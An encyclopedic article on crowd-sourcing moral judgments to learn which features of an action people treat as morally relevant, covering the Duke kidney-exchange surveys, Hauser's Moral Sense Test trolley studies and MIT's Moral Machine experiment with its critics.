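# Crowd-Sourcing Moral Judgments to Learn Which Features of an Action Are Morally Relevant

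## What it means to ask a crowd which features matter morally

Crowd-sourcing moral judgments means putting moral questions to many people, usually online, and pooling their answers. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists do it to find out which features people think are morally relevant. A *morally relevant feature* is a fact about an action, its setting or the people it affects that bears on whether the action is right or wrong. Some of these researchers then use the pooled answers to train or adjust software that makes moral choices.

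A hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. One patient is 30, had five alcoholic drinks a day before the diagnosis and has no dependents. The other is 70, rarely drank and is raising a grandchild. Which of these differences should decide who gets the kidney, and which should the hospital ignore? In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) first asked one group of respondents which facts about a patient ought to count. They then asked members of the public in a second group to make choices like this one, with the same two ages and the same five drinks a day.

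A researcher who reports that age "matters" in such a choice could mean any of three things. *Stated relevance* is what people say should or should not count when asked directly. *Inferred influence* is how much a feature shifts people's judgments, estimated from their answers to cases in which the feature varies. *Actual relevance* is whether the feature bears on right and wrong, whatever people say or do.

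A feature can have any one of these without the others. Suppose the two patients also differ in race. Most of the people whom Freedman and colleagues asked did not accept race as a ground for priority, so its stated relevance is low. A respondent could still favour patients of one race over a long run of choices, never notice, and sincerely deny it. If race has no bearing on who should get a kidney, it would then have influence but neither of the others. This example is hypothetical. The patients in the survey differed only in features that respondents had accepted, so the answers cannot show whether race influenced choices. The layout of the screen could also have influence alone. Freedman and colleagues reversed the order of the two patients for half of their respondents, in case people tended to favour whichever patient came first.

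Conversely, someone may say that dependents should count and then always pick the younger patient, regardless of who has dependents. A fact could also matter even if nobody mentions it or responds to it, because nobody has thought of it. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether it is relevant that one candidate for a kidney has made a large donation to medical research and the other has not. Few respondents may raise the point, but that doesn't settle whether the donation is relevant.

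Surveys and experiments measure stated relevance and inferred influence, but actual relevance is harder to establish. In his 2009 essay *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach recalls David Hume's warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is", which some philosophers take to mean that nobody can learn what is right from how people actually decide. Wallach agrees with keeping the two inquiries separate, but thinks these philosophers' heavy stress on reasoning has left a fragmented picture of how people make moral decisions. People's answers could still be evidence about actual relevance, much as testimony is evidence about an accident, but someone has to argue that those answers are reliable.

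### Asking for features, and inferring them from choices

The direct way to elicit judgments is to ask people which features matter. Freedman and colleagues asked respondents to name things that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and things that it "morally ought NOT to take into account". Because respondents supply the list, it depends less on the researchers' hunches. But respondents list only what comes to mind. Few mentioned a patient's criminal record, and Freedman and colleagues note that many more might have said it should count if the survey had asked about it by name. The instructions also gave age as an example, which probably led more people to list it.

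The indirect method is to present cases with different features and infer from people's answers which features influenced their judgments. The usual question is a *forced pairwise comparison*, which shows two options and requires the respondent to choose one. Respondents can't answer "neither" or "toss a coin", so a person with no preference still has to pick one.

A researcher can learn very little from a single answer of this kind. If a respondent gives the kidney to the 30-year-old, age may have decided it, or the respondent may dislike giving weight to dependents, or may be indifferent and guessing. The researcher therefore needs many comparisons. Three features with two values each make eight possible patients, who can be paired in 28 ways. In four of those pairs, the patients differ only in whether they have dependents. If people choose the patient with dependents about half the time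 in those four, dependents have no overall influence that the method can detect (though half the crowd might favour patients with dependents and the other half those without). If they choose that patient 80 per cent of the time, dependents have a good deal of influence.

Eight more pairs isolate age or drinking in the same way, four for each. The remaining 16 differ in two or three features at once, and to use them a researcher needs a model of how features combine. The simplest is an *additive model*, in which each feature contributes a fixed weight whatever other features are present:

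score = (weight for being young) + (weight for rarely drinking) + (weight for having dependents),

where a patient collects a weight only if the description fits. Say the weights are 3, 2 and 2. The younger patient in the example scores 3 and the older one scores 4, so the model predicts that people will give the kidney to the older one. In practice the researcher runs this backwards: the choices are known, and a computer searches for the weights whose predictions match them best.

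The model makes a strong assumption by treating weights as fixed: heavy drinking lowers a patient's score by two points whether the patient is 30 or 70. If a respondent forgives drinking in the young but holds it against the old, the computer will return a weight somewhere in between, which describes neither attitude. A weight also doesn't show why a feature influenced people's judgments. People may favour the young because youth matters to them in itself, or because they treat age as a *proxy*, a feature that indicates another one, in this case the years of life that the transplant would add.

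Researchers often use the two methods together. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making* (2025), a qualitative study of kidney allocation, participants first said which facts about patients should and should not count, then made three pairwise comparisons. The comparisons included the years of life each patient could expect to gain, so that participants did not have to guess this from age.

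Most respondents in this research give *lay judgments*, meaning moral judgments by people with no special training in ethics or in the domain. This is an obvious weakness when choosing real patients. Freedman and colleagues present their own survey as a proof of concept and say that a real exchange would have to involve medical experts and others with a stake. They add that medical training does not seem especially helpful for deciding how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

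People disagree, so anyone who wants one policy from many respondents needs an *aggregation* rule, which turns their judgments into a single ranking, weight or decision. If the answers go into a machine-learning system, they become its *training signal*, the data that the system is fitted to. The system then learns to reproduce whatever influenced the respondents, including both good and bad reasons, unless its designers do something to separate them.

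### The Duke project and the 2017 proposal

The plan to combine these methods to build a moral machine developed at Duke University in North Carolina. In 2015, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong won a $200,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The project summary in the institute's *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence* lists three sources of morally relevant features: theories in moral philosophy, surveys in moral psychology, and machine learning to find the factors that affect human judgments. The team also hoped that people would one day compare their judgments with the system's output and see where bias, partiality or inattention had distorted those judgments.

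That hope is hard to reconcile with the third source, because machine learning applied to human judgments finds whatever sways people, including the biases the team wanted to expose. Separating those biases from the other influences requires moral philosophy or people's own stated views about what should not count.

Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Duke programme that puts students on research teams, describes the work in 2017 and 2018. One group asked people, in person and online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, what kidney exchange algorithms should and should not take into account. Another had people play an economic game and rate how wrong their own and their partner's actions were. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, by Chan, Doyle and colleagues, describes a follow-on project that involved crowd-sourcing judgments about which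 features "are and should be seen as relevant", varying those features systematically across scenarios, and training an algorithm to predict people's judgments. The researchers wanted to see how the features interact, which an additive model with fixed weights cannot show.

Conitzer and colleagues state the method most clearly in their 2017 paper. They begin by criticizing most AI research for ranking actions by their consequences alone. Most people think it is immoral to take a healthy patient's organs to save two or even five others, so people must consider more than consequences. In an economic game that illustrates the same point, one player gets $100 and may give some of it back to the experimenter, who triples that sum and passes it to a second player. If she gives back $50, the second player receives $150 and may return any amount to her. A purely selfish player would return nothing,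 but in experiments people generally return some of the money. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that many feel it would be wrong to keep everything after the first player has trusted them. Here the first player's past action is a morally relevant feature that a list of final payoffs would leave out.

In Conitzer and colleagues' proposal, researchers first describe each dilemma as a list of feature values. For a self-driving car about to crash, the list might include the expected number of deaths under each course of action and who was at fault. For a kidney transplant, it might include the probability that the patient's body rejects the kidney and how urgently the patient needs it. Conitzer and colleagues thought the AI of 2017 could not work from descriptions in ordinary language, though language models now can. They wanted abstract features that would apply across domains, and looked for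 them in the psychological and philosophical literature.

People then read the dilemmas and judge which action is morally right, and their judgments serve as the labels. Finally, a learning algorithm uses the labelled lists to train a classifier, a program that sorts new cases into "right" and "wrong". The classifier could also estimate how wrong an action is, or the probability that it is wrong. Conitzer and colleagues wanted a classifier whose workings people can interpret, because in ethics one often needs to be able to explain why an action is right as well as act correctly.

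In this scheme the crowd judges the cases, but the researchers choose the features. In another of the paper's examples, a runaway train will kill one person unless somebody diverts it, in which case it will kill one other person. A standard game tree shows the two options as symmetrical, with one death on each side. Many people see a large moral difference between killing and letting die, but the tree doesn't represent it unless someone adds a label marking one option as "passive". Similarly, a classifier can't take account of a feature missing from its list, however many people label the cases. The Duke kidney work partly addressed this problem by asking the public to suggest features as well.

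Conitzer and colleagues think such a system could judge better than the people it learned from. One respondent's idiosyncratic mistake is "washed out in the aggregate", so the trained classifier may disagree with some of the labels it learned from. But pooling would not remove an error that most respondents share. The classifier might also identify general principles that people follow without knowing it. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whose judgments to pool. A designer could adopt the values of one person or group, let models of many people vote on each case, or keep only the values that everyone shares.

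They also warn that the wording of a dilemma, or the order in which dilemmas appear, can shift people's answers consistently in one direction. This limits the argument, because adding respondents will not average the shift away if they all read the same wording. A machine has to reproduce these framing effects if it is meant to predict human judgments, but may have to avoid them if it is meant to judge coherently.

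### The alternative: start from a moral theory

The older approach is to program ethical rules into the machine. In 2005, Allen, Smit and Wallach sorted the strategies for building moral machines into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid ones in *Artificial Morality*. Wallach later explained that a top-down design uses rules or a theory, such as the Ten Commandments or the greatest good for the greatest number, to guide how the system works. In a bottom-up design, the system learns the rules from experience instead of being given them in advance. Wallach doubted that either would be enough alone. Even applying the greatest-good principle, which looks like simple arithmetic, would require a computer to know a great deal about the world, human psychology and the effects of each action.

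Learning from a crowd's judgments is a bottom-up method, and the Duke team used that term for their kidney survey. But the method is partly top-down if a researcher takes the features from a philosophy book and only the labels from the public.

The book Conitzer and colleagues had in mind was by Bernard Gert, a Dartmouth philosopher who had drawn up what they call a very inclusive list of morally relevant features. Gert (2011) explains in *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory* that the list consists of questions to ask when someone is thinking of breaking a moral rule, such as the rule against deceiving people, and that the answers are the relevant features. Some questions concern the consequences of breaking the rule, of keeping it and of the alternatives. Others concern the relationship between the person breaking the rule and the person affected, what the affected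 person wants and believes, whether the violation is intentional or merely foreseen, and whether the situation is an emergency. The person considering the violation then describes the case using only these features and asks whether they would be willing for everyone to know that any violation with the same features is allowed.

Gert compares morality to grammar because every competent speaker can use a language, but few can describe its rules. If he is right, people may be more reliable when they judge a well-described case than when they name the features that matter, and an open question about what ought to count will miss features they know how to use. Gert wants a list to remind people of such features and to keep out facts that should have no influence. The list may not cover the kidney case, since giving the organ to one patient rather than the other may break no moral rule.

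Agreement on the features would not settle every choice either. Gert holds that informed and impartial people who accept the same facts and the same relevant features can still rank the harms and benefits differently, so some moral questions have more than one acceptable answer. Two people could agree that age and dependents count and that past drinking does not, yet one might give the kidney to the 30-year-old and the other to the grandparent. A survey can record how many people favor each recipient, but in Gert's view both choices may be acceptable.

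## The Moral Sense Test: features that sway people who do not cite them

If morality resembles grammar in the way Gert supposes, people will respond to features that they cannot name. Psychologists could check this with the Moral Sense Test, a website that a Harvard University laboratory opened in 2003. Visitors read short dilemmas and said whether an action was permissible. Some then had to explain why they had judged two similar cases differently.

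The laboratory relied on volunteers. In Edge's online launch notice, *The Moral Sense Test* (2003), the psychologist Marc Hauser asked readers to take the ten-minute test and tell friends and colleagues of all ages about it. Science News also directed its readers to the site, and others came through discussion forums and word of mouth. The resulting sample was large but probably leans towards people who enjoy moral puzzles.

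Visitors could also find out what the researchers expected. The team explained in the Moral Sense Test's *Frequently asked questions* that it was holding back early results because knowing the hypothesis could bias people's answers. But the site's description of the project, which Edge reprinted, already included the claim that "most of our moral intuitions are unconscious, involuntary, and universal". Someone who had read that might not try hard to find a reason for their judgments.

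### One pair of cases, worked through

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, analysed answers from about 5,000 visitors from 120 countries, though most were from the United States. Each visitor judged three dilemmas and a control question with an obvious answer, such as whether a doctor with an unlimited supply of a drug may give it to a dying patient.

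Two of the dilemmas were well known in philosophy. Denise can turn a runaway train away from five people and onto a side track where it will kill one. Frank can save five people by shoving a large man off a footbridge into the train's path. Among the 2,646 people who saw one of these cases first, 89 per cent said Denise may turn the train and 11 per cent said Frank may shove the man. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) later repeated the comparison in *Many Labs 2*, a large replication project. FORRT's *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives their effect as about half the original size (1.35 standard deviations against 2.50), which is still very large.

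Denise and Frank differ in at least three ways, any of which could explain the gap. Frank uses the man's body to stop the train, whereas the death on Denise's side track does nothing to help the five. Frank also touches his victim, and he creates a new threat while Denise redirects an existing one.

Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote a second pair to isolate the first difference. Ned and Oscar each stand beside a switch that will send a runaway train onto a side track for a while. A heavy object on the side track will slow the train and give five men time to escape. In Ned's case the heavy object is a man, and in Oscar's case a man is standing in front of the object. Both would kill one person to save five by throwing a switch, without touching anyone. But if the man stepped off the track, Ned's plan would fail, while Oscar's would still work. The man's death is therefore part of Ned's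 means but only a side effect of Oscar's plan. According to the *principle of double effect*, harming someone for a greater good may be permissible when the harm is a foreseen side effect, but not when it is the means.

Of the 2,612 people who were given one of these cases first, 56 per cent said that Ned may throw the switch and 72 per cent said that Oscar may. Hauser and colleagues concluded that people, as a group, use the principle. The effect size was 0.17, much smaller than the 0.78 for Denise and Frank. Researchers usually call 0.1 small and 0.5 large.

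That conclusion depends on the two texts differing in nothing else that matters, but Ned's text calls the man a "heavy object" and Oscar's doesn't. In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues attribute the gap to this wording. The scenarios printed in the 2007 paper also differ in that Oscar's train driver faints while Ned's apparently stays conscious, so some readers may have felt that Ned should leave the matter to the driver.

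Suppose that calling a man an object by itself lowers approval of Ned's action by 10 points. Then the difference between means and side effect accounts for at most 6 of the 16 points. If the wording lowers approval by all 16, the principle explains none of the gap. More volunteers would make the 16-point estimate more precise but wouldn't show how much each factor contributes. To separate the two, a researcher needs further versions of the case, such as one in which Ned's victim still stops the train but the text never calls him an object.

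Greene and colleagues ran a similar pair without the phrase, and the ratings did not differ significantly. But they did not compare otherwise identical texts with and without the phrase, so their explanation of the earlier result is a plausible guess. When they reanalysed a larger set of cases from the Moral Sense Test, they did find that people judged harm as a means more harshly, even when the agent only pulled a lever or threw a switch. Greene accepts in *Solving the Trolley Problem* (2016) that this effect exists and is relatively weak.

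### What people said when asked why

Hauser and colleagues next examined the explanations of 597 people who had approved of Denise and disapproved of Frank. They set aside 267 that were blank or added facts to the story, such as that the five men would hear the train coming. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it cited any factual difference between the two cases as the reason for judging them differently. Even by this generous standard, only 30 per cent of the remaining 330 people gave a sufficient explanation. Others wrote that it was a gut feeling, or said that saving five is better than saving one in Denise's case and that killing is wrong in Frank's, without explaining why the same reasoning did not apply to both. Among people who had read some moral philosophy, 41 per cent gave a sufficient explanation, compared with 27 per cent of those who had not.

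The evidence for Ned and Oscar is more limited. Few people judged the two cases differently in one sitting, probably because the texts look so alike. So the researchers contacted people who had seen only one case and sent them the other, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 allowed Oscar's action and forbade Ned's. After the researchers discarded explanations that were blank or added assumptions, 23 explanations remained, of which three were sufficient.

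Three out of 23 is a striking fraction, but some of the 68 may have had nothing to explain. A person whose answers wander over five months can easily approve of one case and reject the other without using any principle. The researchers had also written only to people who had already forbidden Ned's action or allowed Oscar's, so nobody in the follow-up could show the opposite pattern, which would have given some idea of how much of this was chance. (A later study of kidney choices put the same cases to the same people repeatedly to measure such changes.)

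*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) used many more cases. Its 332 participants each rated 32 scenarios on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The scenarios formed 18 pairs, six for each of three principles: that harm by action is worse than harm by omission, that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and that harm with physical contact is worse than harm without it. In one pair testing the action principle, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a boxcar, while Jeff declines to pull a lever that would stop the man from dropping.

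The researchers then showed participants up to five pairs again, side by side, using only pairs on which the participant's ratings had followed the principle. They reminded participants which case they had judged more permissible and asked them to justify the difference.

| | Action v. omission | Means v. side effect | Contact v. no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in ratings, six pairs | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
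| Effect size (*d*), smallest to largest | 0.13 to 0.84 | 0.15 to 0.70 | 0.07 to 0.62 |
| Justifications that could account for the judgments | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Justifications that expressed uncertainty | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Justifications that denied any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |

In this table, *d* is the average gap divided by how much the gap varied from person to person. Ratings moved in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, and the gap was statistically significant in 17. The percentages are shares of 526 written justifications, not of participants, since one person could write several. Of the adequate justifications, 95 per cent relied on the principle the pair was meant to test.

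Random answering could explain some of the poor justifications here too, because a participant who clicked carelessly has no reason to give. But carelessness alone would not explain why people justified the contact pairs nearly twice as often as the means pairs, when both produced gaps of about the same average size. People seem to respond to whether a harm is a means but have trouble saying so.

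### When the feature has the wrong name

Greene and colleagues suspected that "contact" was a stand-in for *personal force*, their term for moving the victim with one's own muscles. A man who pushes someone off a footbridge with his hands does both, so they separated the two by having him push with a pole. Participants judged him about as harshly for using the pole as for using his hands. They were more lenient when he stood next to the victim and opened a trapdoor with a switch (*d* = 0.40). In another story, a man on a rescue mission lightens his speedboat by getting a passenger off it. On the seven-point scale, participants gave him 2.28 for pushing the passenger with his hands, 2.33 for using an oar and 3.3 for accelerating so that the passenger fell off.

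Personal force also made a difference only in some cases. In a reanalysis of the 2006 scenarios, force lowered the average rating from 3.58 to 2.92 when the harm was a means. When the harm was a side effect, the rating rose from 4.25 to 4.53, a change small enough to be chance. An additive model has to give force a single weight. If all four kinds of case were equally common, that weight would be about −0.2, which is far smaller than the drop when the harm was a means and in the opposite direction to the change when it was a side effect.

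Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated these experiments in 45 countries. Personal force affected judgments in every cultural cluster they tested. It interacted with intention in the Western cluster, but the evidence for this interaction was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern clusters.

### What a machine would learn

If a designer asked the public which features a moral machine should consider, many people would probably mention whether someone acted or merely let something happen. Far fewer would mention whether a harm was a means or a side effect, since only about a third of the justifications accounted for the means pairs even when both cases were on the screen. A system built from that list would then treat Ned and Oscar alike.

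If a designer instead trains the system on people's judgments, the system will learn that pushing a man with a pole is worse than dropping him through a trapdoor. Removing force from the list of features may not solve this problem, because in the best-known dilemmas, people who use force also use their victim as a means. A model without force as a feature will attribute some of force's effect to the use of the victim as a means.

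It is less clear how many people would object to a machine that gives moral weight to force or contact. Nobody asked the participants in the 2006 study whether a machine should follow the contact principle. One participant wrote that an earlier judgment that had followed the principle was "hard to justify now", and Cushman and colleagues take such remarks to show that people often reject the principle once they notice it. But only 13 per cent of the justifications for contact pairs denied that there was a moral difference, and most gave an adequate reason.

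People who cannot state a principle might still endorse it if someone showed it to them. Hauser and colleagues objected that a person who picks a principle from a list may only be rationalizing a judgment already made. That is a good objection if the question is what caused the judgment. A designer instead wants to know whether people want the machine to use the feature, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether they thought of it first. It would be sensible to infer influential features from people's judgments, then describe each feature to them and ask whether it should count. Some may recognize a reason they hadn't been able to put into words, while others may decide that the feature shouldn't have influenced them.

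A second reply is that someone can have a good reason without being able to state it. *Reviving Rawls' linguistic analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) draws the same comparison with grammar as Gert. But correct English is more or less whatever competent speakers accept, whereas a moral judgment that everyone shares could still be mistaken. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between action and omission, and between means and side effect, also affect people's non-moral representations of events, which in turn help to produce their moral judgments. People may be following a sound principle, or they may just see some deaths as more the agent's doing and judge accordingly. Some philosophers defend double effect because it feels right. Greene and colleagues argue that if this feeling depends partly on muscle power, these philosophers must either argue that muscle power matters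 morally too or find another defense of double effect.

### Rating relevance directly

Some psychologists ask people to rate relevance directly instead of giving them cases to judge. The version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in use since 2011 begins by asking people how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. Respondents rate each consideration, such as whether someone suffered emotionally or whether someone showed a lack of respect for authority, from "not at all relevant" to "extremely relevant". One item, whether someone was good at maths, is included to catch people who aren't reading.

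These ratings are an almost pure measure of stated relevance. They record people's theories of their own moral thinking, and the contact and means results give reason to doubt that these theories are complete. None of the 15 scored items covers whether a harm came about through an action or an omission, as a means or a side effect, or by physical force, so the questionnaire could not have detected the features found with the Moral Sense Test. To learn whether the ratings predict judgments, a researcher would need the same people to judge cases in which the rated features vary.

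A 2023 revision of the questionnaire replaced the relevance ratings with moral statements, and respondents now say how well each one describes them. This is still a self-report, so a person who has never noticed that they care about personal force won't report it in the new format either.

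## The Moral Machine: weights inferred from forty million choices

Another experiment inferred people's moral priorities from millions of choices instead of asking people to describe them. In June 2016, a team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. The site went viral. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million people in 233 countries, dependencies and territories had made by December 2017.

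In one of the crashes, the car will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal if it stays on course. If it swerves, it will kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor sees drawings of both outcomes under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and can click a button to read a written description. As in any forced pairwise comparison, the visitor has to choose one outcome, which they do by clicking on its drawing.

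### How the site built its crashes

The researchers varied nine features. Six describe the possible victims: whether they are humans or pets, how many there are, and their age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three describe the situation: whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether that group is in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. This kind of study is called a *conjoint experiment*. It varies several features at random across the options so that researchers can estimate each feature's effect on people's choices.

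Visitors judged crashes in sessions of 13. Two crashes tested each of the six victim features, and the program drew the characters in the thirteenth at random. For a crash about age, it drew between one and five pairs of characters, such as a boy and a man, or a woman and an elderly woman. The younger member of each pair went into one group and the older into the other, so the groups had the same size and the same mix of men and women. For a crash about numbers, it put the same characters on both sides, then gave one side up to four extra characters. The program then chose at random which group the car was heading for, whether one group was in the car, and what the crossing signals showed. Awad and colleagues count about 26 million possible crashes, excluding the fully random ones.

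The Moral Sense Test's result for Ned and Oscar depended on two hand-written stories that differed in more ways than the researchers intended. The Moral Machine's design avoids this weakness because an oddity in one crash has almost no effect among millions of others. However, one group could be both older and larger than the other only in the random crash, so the main results don't show how many elderly people visitors would sacrifice to save one child.

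### From choices to weights

Awad and colleagues measured each feature's influence by its *average marginal component effect* (AMCE). This is the change in the chance that an option is spared when one of its features changes, averaged over all combinations of the other features. Suppose, for example, that a group of young pedestrians and a group of old ones are crossing, one group legally and the other illegally, and that 100 people judge each of four crashes.

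| Crash | Spare the young | Spare the old |
|---|---|---|
| Young cross legally, car is heading for the old | 95 | 5 |
| Young cross legally, car is heading for the young | 85 | 15 |
| Young cross illegally, car is heading for the old | 65 | 35 |
| Young cross illegally, car is heading for the young | 55 | 45 |

People spared the young in 300 of the 400 answers and the old in 100, so the AMCE of being young is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The same table gives the other two weights. People spared whichever group was crossing legally 95 + 85 + 35 + 45 = 260 times, so the AMCE of crossing legally is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. They let the car stay on course 95 + 15 + 65 + 45 = 220 times, so the AMCE of inaction is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

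Because a younger group always faced an older one, an AMCE of 0.50 here means that respondents favoured the younger group by three to one, not that half of them favoured it. The AMCE would have been smaller if the site had also shown many crashes with young people on both sides, since youth cannot favour either group in those crashes. Awad and colleagues expect that giving such evenly matched crashes an equal share of the data would halve the effects of five of the six victim features. The size of a weight therefore depends partly on which comparisons the researchers chose to show.

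The plain average also depends on how often each combination appears. If the young crossed legally in three-quarters of the invented crashes, the average for age would rise from 0.50 to 0.65 without anyone changing their mind. Awad and colleagues had a similar problem, because their site showed crashes without crossing signals more often than crashes with them. They reweighted the answers so that each legal situation counted equally. They also checked that the estimates stayed much the same from the first crash in a session to the thirteenth, and whichever side of the screen an outcome appeared on.

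### What visitors favoured

The strongest preference was for sparing humans over pets, followed by sparing more lives over fewer. Awad and colleagues plot these two effects without giving their values. The preference for sparing the young came next, with an AMCE of 0.49, so visitors spared the younger group about 75 times in 100. The smallest preference was for staying on course, at 0.06, or about 53 choices in 100, and the second smallest was for sparing pedestrians over passengers. Visitors also favoured people crossing legally, people of higher status, the fit, and women.

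Because the crashes were random, the team could compare individual characters. Visitors spared a baby in a stroller, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman most often. A girl's chance of being spared was 15 percentage points higher than that of an adult man or woman, and a cat's was 16 points lower. Visitors spared criminals less often than dogs but more often than cats.

Nearly half a million visitors also gave their age, gender, education, income, politics and religious views. The nine preferences varied somewhat in strength between demographic groups, but none reversed. Men and women both preferred to spare women, for example, though women did so more strongly.

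Differences between countries were larger. The team took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped them by the similarity of their nine weights. Three clusters emerged:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for the young was much weaker than elsewhere, and so was its preference for people of higher status.
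- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America together with France and some countries with French influence. It favoured the young, women and the fit more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly.

These differences are a matter of degree. Japan had the weakest preference for sparing the larger group of the 130 countries. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports that Japan's AMCE was still 0.374, which means that Japanese visitors spared the larger group about 69 times in 100.

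Some of the national differences correlate with economic conditions. Awad and colleagues measured the effect of status by comparing executives with homeless people, and found that visitors from more unequal countries favoured the executives more. They suggest that people who encounter inequality every day may absorb it into their moral preferences. If so, the weight on status is poor evidence that status is morally relevant.

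### A rule against what the visitors did

In 2017, the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving issued what Awad and colleagues describe as the first official guidelines for such choices. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as the visitors did. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between victims by personal features such as age. The visitors spared younger people over older ones about three times out of four, and their choices also depended on gender, fitness and status.

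The visitors' choices don't refute Rule 9. An AMCE measures inferred influence, and the commission could accept that age sways people while denying that it should. One reason to have a rule against discrimination is that people are inclined to discriminate. Rule 9 also doesn't prove the visitors wrong, because some may have treated age as a proxy for the years of life a victim would lose, and the commission would have to answer that reason. The choices alone don't show how many visitors did this.

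Awad and colleagues don't ask policymakers to follow the majority, but they say a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why and should expect a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child.

### Who answered

Visitors to the site were self-selected. About 70 per cent were men, and most of those who filled in the survey were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted only their American respondents to match census figures for age, gender, income and education. The strongest effects barely changed, and only the preference for pedestrians shifted noticeably. The researchers acknowledge that reweighting assumes, for instance, that young women who visited the site resemble young women who did not.

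Another problem is that the worldwide averages give the most weight to the countries with the most participants, such as the United States and Russia. Counting every country equally would give Luxembourg as much weight as India, while counting by population would let a few large countries dominate. Awad and colleagues consider each weighting defensible but open to criticism.

Two critics, Bigman and Gray (2020), provided better evidence on whether the website's unusual visitors explain its results. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, they surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. About half had to say which of two groups a self-driving car should be programmed to kill to save the other. Their preferences closely matched those on the website, so its unusual visitors cannot fully explain the results,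 at least in these two countries.

The strength of a preference is harder to compare. When Bigman and Gray asked about gender alone, 87.7 per cent chose to save women, a gap of 75 points. On the website, the gap for age was 49 points, and the gap for gender was smaller. Someone who only slightly prefers to save women can choose them every time if gender is all they are told, but may give more weight to something else when the scenario includes other details.

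### The option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray mainly objected that the website gave people no way to say that a feature should be ignored. They offered the other half of their respondents a third answer, to treat the lives of both groups equally. When the choice was between men and women, 97.9 per cent chose this answer, and when it was between children and elderly people, about 80 per cent did. It was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

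In the reply printed with Bigman and Gray's comment, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first two answers mentioned killing and the third did not. They suggested an equally accurate wording for the third, in which the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tried a less flattering version with 843 Americans, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most still chose equal treatment for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues noted that on half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 points lower than in the first study. The wording therefore affects the answers considerably, but it can't explain such large majorities for ignoring gender, fitness and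 status.

In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans to choose between two self-driving cars. The first based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve. The second also used personal features. Almost 90 per cent chose the first.

Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors could have ignored age if they wanted to, since every crash differed in something else as well, and that if millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. It would disappear if nearly everyone ignored age, but a large minority could ignore it without being noticed. Suppose half the visitors always spare the young and the other half ignore age, sparing the young half the time by chance. Together they spare the young 75% of the time, which gives an AMCE of 0.50, almost exactly what the site found.

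The same arithmetic is also a problem for Bigman and Gray. If 80 per cent of the visitors had ignored age, the AMCE could not have exceeded 0.20. Unless the visitors were very different from the survey respondents, many people who say that a car should treat young and old equally must favour the young when they are shown a specific crash. For these people, age has an inferred influence on their choices even though they do not state that it is relevant.

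The website had collected some stated preferences, which the 2018 paper left out. After 13 crashes, visitors could set a slider for each feature, with the midpoint meaning that the feature should make no difference. The reply reports the settings of 585,531 people. The most common setting was the midpoint for gender, fitness, swerving and pedestrians, but not for species, number, age or obeying the law, all of which had also had strong effects in the crashes. Status was the exception, because visitors had favoured people of higher status in the crashes but most often set its slider to the midpoint. Awad and colleagues concede that these visitors would probably be unhappy if a car acted on the bias in their choices.

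The sliders may have exaggerated the agreement between visitors' choices and their stated views. Each slider started at a position the site had estimated from the visitor's choices, and people tend to stay near a starting point. More than 99 per cent of visitors moved at least one slider, but they may not have moved the others, or moved any of them far enough to reflect their views.

Both sides have evidence that people don't want a car to copy their choices about status. The same is probably true of gender and fitness. The evidence on age is less clear, because most people rejected using age when "treat equally" was a written option, but not when they had to drag a slider to an unlabelled midpoint. Neither method is much use to people who are torn between the answers. Researchers later examined this problem in interviews about kidney allocation.

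### What the crashes left out

Awad and colleagues chose the nine features, so the site could not be used to identify any others. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if race had been included. The pooled choices might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race. Awad and colleagues left race out, presumably because they did not think a car's rules should consider it. They had therefore made a moral judgment about relevance before collecting any data.

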